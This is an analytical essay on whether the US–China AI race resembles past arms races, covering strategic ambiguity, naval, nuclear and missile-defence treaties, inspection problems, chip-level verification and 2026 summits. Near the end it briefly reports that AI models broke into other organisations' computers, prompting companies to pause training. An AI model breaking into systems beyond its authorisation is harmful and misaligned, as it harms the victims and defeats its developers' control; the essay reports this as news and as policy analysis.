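The owner of such a discovery may be unable to prove that it has one. A state can display a missile and still use it later, but a hacking tool loses its value once the victim knows of it. In a later article, Green and Long argued that states tend to reveal secret capabilities that they can replace or that rivals would struggle to counter, and to conceal the rest. A leader in AI might therefore hide the advantage that would make a rival back down. Each side could then enter a crisis expecting to win, without knowing that the other already had access to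 its computer systems.

Small differences in ability may also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks attractive for several moves and then fails. A system that can look ahead past the failure can set this trap for a system that cannot. Improving the weaker system may make no difference until it can also look that far ahead, and then the trap stops working. A test score would not show where that threshold was.

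Wohlforth's question about which measure to use also arises for AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in, and lists cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions among the possibilities. The United States could have the best model while China uses AI in more factories. Bauschard argues that the lead that matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. Until leaders can measure that difference, each country can worry about the areas where the other is ahead.

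### Ambiguity or speed

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She worries less about the capability itself than about the mistakes governments might make while guessing. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer, provided rivals can observe each other's progress. AGI might even help prevent wars by forecasting how each government would react to the other's moves.

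Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the danger is speed itself. Companies and governments are tempted to neglect safety when they compete. He notes that companies used to hold back some models for many months before release, but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Governments also have less time to understand each other. American and Soviet officials had years to work out ideas about deterrence and set up hotlines, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

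Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the wait is already short, and there is little room to shorten it further.

Faster AI progress also makes a rival's capabilities harder to judge, because a government's information about them goes out of date sooner. Even if the government tries to allow for progress since then, it has to guess the rate. Kreps's argument depends on rivals seeing more of each other's work as development gets faster, but competition gives them reasons to hide that work.

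Accurate information about the balance of power can also alarm a rival. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States had far stronger nuclear forces than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength, and many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for this weakness. If AI were about to give one country a decisive advantage, clear evidence of it would alarm rivals more than vague evidence. Ambiguity is most dangerous when no such advantage is near, because accurate information would then reassure them.

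Karl Mueller thinks that leaders' beliefs about how fast a country is approaching AGI, and what AGI would do for it, matter more than the facts. But he does not think that fear alone causes war, because leaders also have to decide that an attack would leave them better off, and they usually avoid risks that they know to be large. Fearon similarly doubts that leaders who believed their first-strike capability had improved would coolly decide to use it. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A false belief about AI could cause an arms race without causing a war, because building more weapons is much less risky than using them.

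Uncertainty can also lead to inaction. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and other experts for a 2026 OpenAI paper, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, described the problem as "massive uncertainty". He said that decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it could not add four-digit numbers. The paper suggests that this doubt may have produced a false stability, in which governments put off expensive preparations because nobody can show they are necessary.

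These interviews are useful evidence about Americans who advise on policy, but not about governments in general. The 18 people the paper thanks for speaking to its authors include OpenAI's chief economist but no Chinese official. Pruet and his co-authors also argue that a state is less likely to attack first if it thinks it has time to respond to a rival's AI. That is reasonable, but they base it on their own analysis, not on the behaviour of any government.

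### American statements and American policy

American leaders often talk as if the country with the best AI will dominate the rest. In September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has said it wants global dominance in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some members of the Biden administration had also come to expect AGI to arrive suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

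Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of belief than statements. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, even though this cost American companies money and was likely to provoke Beijing. Officials must have thought that AI mattered a great deal to national security. But they could have chosen the same policy to slow China's development of ordinary weapons, so the restrictions do not show that the whole government expected a decisive advantage.

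The reaction to DeepSeek shows how easily people fit news to their existing views. The Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025, and a week later the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. The model was a real achievement, but the alarm was partly due to people misunderstanding a reported training cost of less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model and left out the research and the chips. Trump described the release as a wake-up call. Some in the industry used it to argue for less regulation, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that it made export controls more important.

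The United States then tightened its chip export controls and later loosened them. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. It reversed that decision in the summer. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) contrasts the reversal with the AI plan that the government published at about the same time, which had the slogan "Winning the Race". The government later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions.

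AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic ideas of winning. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems closely and worry about sharing them even with friendly countries, which might leak them. A government that wanted economic supremacy would treat AI more like oil. Selling chips to China fits the economic idea better, and officials defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A president who was certain that AI would soon let one country dictate to the other would be unlikely to sell China the chips to build it.

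Military spending also suggests that the government did not regard AI as decisive. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure was still only about 0.2 per cent of the whole defence request, though other programmes also contain some AI. Private investors put in far more, and they would have had commercial reasons to invest even if China had no AI industry.

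### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The Chinese term for "general AI" can mean either AGI in the Western sense or AI with many uses. Neither the government nor the Politburo predicted in these statements that the first country to develop general AI would rule the others.

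Later Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adopting it in industry, government and daily life. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip after the United States agreed to allow its sale. They may have feared that the chips contained hidden controls, but they also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought the next few months would decide the balance of power would probably have bought every chip it could get.

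Chinese experts and companies disagree about AGI. A 2025 paper on Chinese critiques of large language models, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found prominent scientists who doubted that today's language models would lead to AGI and favoured other methods. But DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba openly aims for superintelligence. Public evidence suggests that in 2025 China's government was competing hard for industrial strength and technological independence rather than racing for a decisive advantage, though foreign observers cannot rule out a secret government project or that leaders have privately changed their minds.

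Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States tightens its controls and China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Jervis's theory predicts this kind of spiral. China's 2025 restrictions on rare-earth exports are an example of such retaliation, but they responded to tariffs and chip controls that had already hurt China. Chinese leaders had reason to object to those measures whether or not they believed in superintelligence.

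### Who gains from the idea of a race

Transformer traces American talk of an AI race with China to 2017, when China published its AI plan. The article draws on a study of the technology industry its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022.

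The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that these companies have used the AI race to resist stricter competition and privacy rules and to seek government support. Its report *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the combination of economic and security goals a critical asset for American companies because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others.

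People who warn about China's AI progress agree much more about the threat than about the remedy. Zuckerberg wanted freedom to innovate, and Wang wanted military spending. Amodei wants controls on chips, which would also slow his company's Chinese competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for enormous investment in computing and energy, then started a fund that invests in both. Each may be sincere, since people often believe what suits them. Self-interest explains their choice of policy better than it explains their fear of China, which has a strong AI industry and a government hostile to American power.

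The evidence that the companies changed policy is weaker than the evidence that they tried to. A company that wins a defence contract after warning about China might have won it without the warning. The 2022 chip controls, probably the most important American measure against Chinese AI, went against the interests of Nvidia, which wanted to sell its chips. Transformer links those controls to officials who had come from research groups concerned with national security and catastrophic risk. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to Anthropic, funded some of these groups. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The Trump administration later relaxed the controls, which Nvidia had lobbied for. Commercial interests have therefore pushed policy both towards a race and away from one.

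*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim that people associated with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. That is plausible for superintelligence, but not for competition in AI as a whole, which China's government announced itself. Rendall and his co-authors compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's missile estimates fit that description, and satellites eventually corrected them.

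Mueller advises the American government not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces while the United States is ahead and its rival is insecure. He doubts this would be enough, because companies trying to attract investors talk about AGI much more often and more loudly than the government. To win an argument about regulation in Washington, an executive might describe AI as the key to world domination, and officials in Beijing might plan for that.

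## When states hold back

Governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they could have built. If leaders arm because of what they expect from a new weapon, they should be more willing to hold back when they expect little from it. They might also hold back because they and their rivals are equally strong, or because they can check that a rival is complying. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 help to distinguish between these explanations.

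### Battleships, atomic bombs and missile defences

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 battleships, some of them unfinished, if the others made similar cuts. The resulting treaty stopped most battleship construction for ten years. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

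Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage, so the agreement did not depend on equality. Japanese planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need one and a half times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be about 1.4 times as large as its own, and Japan could expect to hold out, but at 60 per cent the American fleet would be almost 1.7 times as large. The delegation's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, therefore opposed the deal. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, overruled him because he believed that Japan would fall further behind in an unlimited race against a much richer country. An American promise not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines made the ratio easier to accept. American leaders, for their part, doubted that Congress would pay for the ships they had planned.

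The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors and hardly needed them, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The signatories competed instead in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. By 1934 the Japanese navy expected to do better without limits, and Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

During the American atomic monopoly, the United States and the Soviet Union both expected too much from the bomb to agree on how to control it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban atomic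 weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and settle the controls afterwards. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never carried out.

President Truman told Baruch not to throw away America's gun until the rest of the world was unable to arm. General Groves thought the American nuclear monopoly might last up to twenty years, which made waiting look safe. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Baruch Plan would have required him to stop it and let foreigners inspect his country, while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more.

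The 1972 ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had justified missile defence as a way of saving lives. Over the next five years both governments largely accepted that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. American satellites could also detect the huge radars that a nationwide defence required. In 1983 they found an unfinished one near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty.

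In the same talks, the two countries failed to limit missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads. The United States was ahead in this technology and began deploying it in 1970. It proposed a ban on further tests, with inspections that the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production but not on testing, which it still needed to do. John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration used the talks to steer competition towards technologies in which it expected to lead.

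In most of these negotiations, states expected little from the weapons and could easily check compliance, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 helps separate the two because it has no inspections. Nixon's government had already decided that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so it risked little by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

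| Negotiation | Relative strength | Expected gain from competing | Could a rival check from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Japan weaker | Low for the cost | Yes | Agreement, until Japan left |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | American monopoly | High | No | No agreement |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Roughly equal | Low | Yes | Agreement, until the United States left in 2002 |
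| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | United States ahead | High for the United States | Not reliably | No agreement |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Uncertain | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | No | Agreement, which the Soviet Union broke |

Governments' expectations of a weapon explain this pattern better than actual parity, which explains little of it. Japan accepted an inferior position, while two roughly equal superpowers could not agree to limit multiple warheads. A government that expects almost nothing from a weapon can give it up even if it can't check on its rivals. If it expects a great deal, it will refuse to sign an agreement, or will cheat if it can, so its rivals need a way to catch it.

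A government that believed AI could produce a decisive advantage would be in much the same position as Truman and Stalin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without this belief, an AI race has no finish line. A country that came second could still catch up, so it would have less reason to sacrifice safety to come first.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival governments often fail to agree on limits to weapons even when limits would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the problem of inspections. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help the other side plan an attack. A state will refuse an agreement if its rival needs more inspection than the state can safely allow.

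The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1946. Inspectors looking for secret atomic plants would have had to travel all over the country, and American bomber crews badly needed maps of it. Saddam Hussein had a similar fear about the inspectors who searched Iraq in the 1990s, and American intelligence did use those inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

Some simple algebra connects this trade-off with beliefs about advantage. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a violation, G what a state would gain by cheating undetected, and L what it would lose if caught. Cheating does not pay if tL is at least (1 − t)G, which means

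t ≥ G / (G + L).

If the gain is 2 and the loss 8, inspectors need only a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the states come to believe that the weapon would bring a decisive advantage, and the gain rises to 32, inspectors would need an 80 per cent chance. If neither state could safely allow inspections good enough to catch more than 30 per cent of violations, they could agree in the first case but not in the second. A belief in decisive advantage therefore makes states keener to cheat and raises the standard of inspection an agreement needs, even if the technology has not changed.

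Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal only what the other side needs to know. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that since the treaty expired, the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement.

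### Why AI is hard to inspect

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI has civilian and military uses throughout the economy, and the same software often serves both. To find out whether a model helps to plan attacks, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, training data and the systems that use it, all of which are commercial or military secrets.

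AI may also make ordinary weapons harder to recognise. A warship needs cabins and life support for its crew, which make it look different from a freighter. A freighter that steers itself needs neither, so it could carry missiles without looking any different. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how governments could keep military uses of AI recognisable, instead of trying to limit AI itself.

The long-range rocket is one example. In the early 1960s, the superpowers based nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Then their armed forces put missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. These choices, which officials made for other reasons, made the two easy to tell apart.

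Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make such choices deliberately. Its members would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct chips or isolated networks, and require it to record its reasoning in a form people could audit. They would refuse to supply military AI to countries that broke the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost companies $600 million a year in sales.

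A watermark would identify the weapons of governments that obeyed the rules, but not a civilian model that an army had copied onto its own computers. Finding such copies would require the intrusive inspections that the cartel is meant to avoid. The cartel would also do nothing about the AI that matters most to a decisive advantage, because a system that does scientific research would ordinarily count as civilian even if it might discover how to track submarines.

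Vaynman and Volpe say that the incentive to cheat would be too strong if the first country to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries. They assume that it could not, and that no major power will be far ahead for long. If they are right, the cartel could make competition more predictable. If a decisive advantage is possible, or governments believe it is, the cartel fails by their own reasoning.

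They also think an agreement between two countries would be too narrow, because many states and companies now have significant AI capabilities. Many can build useful models, but the United States and China together had about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power in 2025, by Adam Segal's figures, so a deal between them on the largest training runs could cover most of the danger.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

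A country could keep its lead but try to prove that it would never use that lead to destroy another state. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this a strategy of restraint. The hard part is finding an action that a peaceful government would take and an aggressive one would not.

Spending money on a peaceful gesture does not distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one. Suppose the United States paid a large sum to show good intentions. A peaceful government would pay it to avoid being attacked while its AI was still immature. An aggressive government would be even more willing to pay, because it would also get the chance to dominate everyone later. A penalty that the country faces only if it breaks its promise works better.

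One proposal is escrow, in which the United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it by attacking. Money is a poor choice. If AI made the American economy double in size every year, a deposit worth 10 per cent of national output would be worth only a little over 1 per cent three years later. Chips might be better, since the United States could keep many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them after an American attack. But the United States might seize the chips on the day it attacked.

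Congress could make an attack harder to order by tightening its control over the use of force, but the effect would depend heavily on the law's wording. A 2014 bill required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-directed first strike might take minutes and involve no soldiers, so a similar law might not cover it. The president can also delay telling most of Congress about covert operations.

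| Measure | What it could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and laws on the use of force | Breaking the promise would cause political trouble | Voters would punish a successful attack |
| Training models to respect other countries' sovereignty | A tested model refuses to help with an attack | No unrestricted copy exists |
| Chips held in escrow | An attack would put valuable property at risk | The loss would outweigh the gains |
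| Weapons that work only in defence | Those weapons cannot strike first | The country has no others |
| Systems that shut down after a first strike | An attack would damage the attacker's own forces | Nobody can fool the trigger or build replacements |

A limit on where a weapon can operate may be easier to check than a rule against striking first. A missile designed to disable itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to know only its position. A weapon designed to fire only after an attack would have to recognise one, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. The owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapon, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked.

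Even imperfect reassurance could help, because a rival is unlikely to be sure that it faces domination. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The combined probability of destruction is 20 per cent. If reassurance halved the last figure, the combined probability would fall to 10 per cent, which might be low enough to make waiting better than attacking. But if China was already certain of the first two claims, the same reassurance would only reduce the probability from 80 per cent to 40. Reassurance therefore works best before anyone has good evidence that a decisive advantage is close.

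Some measures would themselves provide such evidence. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for AI-designed superweapons, Chinese officials might conclude that the Pentagon would soon have them.

### Guarantees built into chips

Special hardware might let a country prove more about how it uses its AI chips while revealing less. In *Part III* of their study of such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting each chip with a small processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that could certify what the chip had done without showing the underlying data. The processor could also block forbidden uses. If two countries did not trust each other's designs, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed.

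Such chips could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, which would slow a leader that was ahead mainly in computing power. They could also let each country switch off many of the other's AI chips. A country that was behind could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Few American presidents would let China switch off the AI chips that American industry uses, although a government that seriously expected China to bomb its data centres might see this as the lesser evil.

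Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for tampering. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Sampling at this rate would therefore be good protection against a large secret training run on altered chips. But a spy might need to compromise only one device to copy a finished model, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

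Approved chips also cannot reveal what happens in a secret data centre full of ordinary ones. Governments would have to track chip production and look for hidden stockpiles, and chips made before the agreement would be especially hard to account for. Even with a limit on computing power, better software could get more out of the same machines, and the AI itself might develop that software.

Proving that a country is not undermining another's nuclear deterrent would be harder still. Negotiators can ban known dangers, as they did with missile defences in 1972, but they cannot list submarine-detection methods that nobody has invented yet. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research effort, and that a follower might be hopelessly behind by the time a new threat appeared. *Demonstrating Restraint* also says the necessary hardware may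 take several years to develop, which is far longer than the American lead.

### Diplomacy in 2026

American and Chinese officials had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges about AI alongside trade talks in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

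In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue between the United States and China had begun and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He described the incident channel as a way for them to warn each other promptly, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI take major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

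The commitment is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how much a human must do. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is technically involved. Kimball had already objected in September that the principle of keeping a human in the loop had no agreed definitions and no means of holding governments to account.

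The American government also asked its own companies for promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

Some of the signatories had recently asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and eventually cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was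 unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Fear of rivals or fear of the machines

American leaders still seem to believe that AI will bring a great advantage, since they have become more anxious to deny it to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent insisted that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition. Afterwards Trump repeated his September slogan that whoever wins AI wins, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

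Chinese leaders' beliefs are harder to judge. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy with licences because it was trying to build its own. Few orders would be consistent with a long competition for technological independence, and so was Chinese policy before the summits.

Fear of accidents and loss of control explains the content of the agreements much better than a loss of interest in winning does. Warnings about incidents, advice on testing and a human check on weapons would all help two countries that still intended to compete. The superpowers made similar arrangements during the Cold War, setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1972 on rules to stop their warships from colliding. Neither arrangement required them to give up missiles or ships. Such agreements need little trust because neither side gains from an accidental war.

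The governments, though, may have held the summits mainly because they wanted calmer relations and better trade, rather than because they feared losing control. Neither has given up anything it valued, and each would want to control its own weapons whatever the other did. Trump also said after the Shenzhen meeting that he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

The companies have done more to show that they fear their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing after their models broke into other organisations' computers, losing time against competitors. They also had other reasons to act, including government investigations and the risk of stricter laws. Amodei still wanted the democracies to stay ahead of China, so his proposal did not depend on believing that a lead had become worthless.

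Alexandr Wang, who placed the "AI War" advertisement and is now Meta's chief AI officer, may have changed his views more. In an essay published on 22 November 2026 and quoted by VOA, he said it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If governments came to share that doubt, they would expect to gain less from winning and might accept limits, much as the naval powers did in 1922. But a leader who thought that only the rival's AI would escape control, or that a little more work would make his own safe, would still have reason to race.
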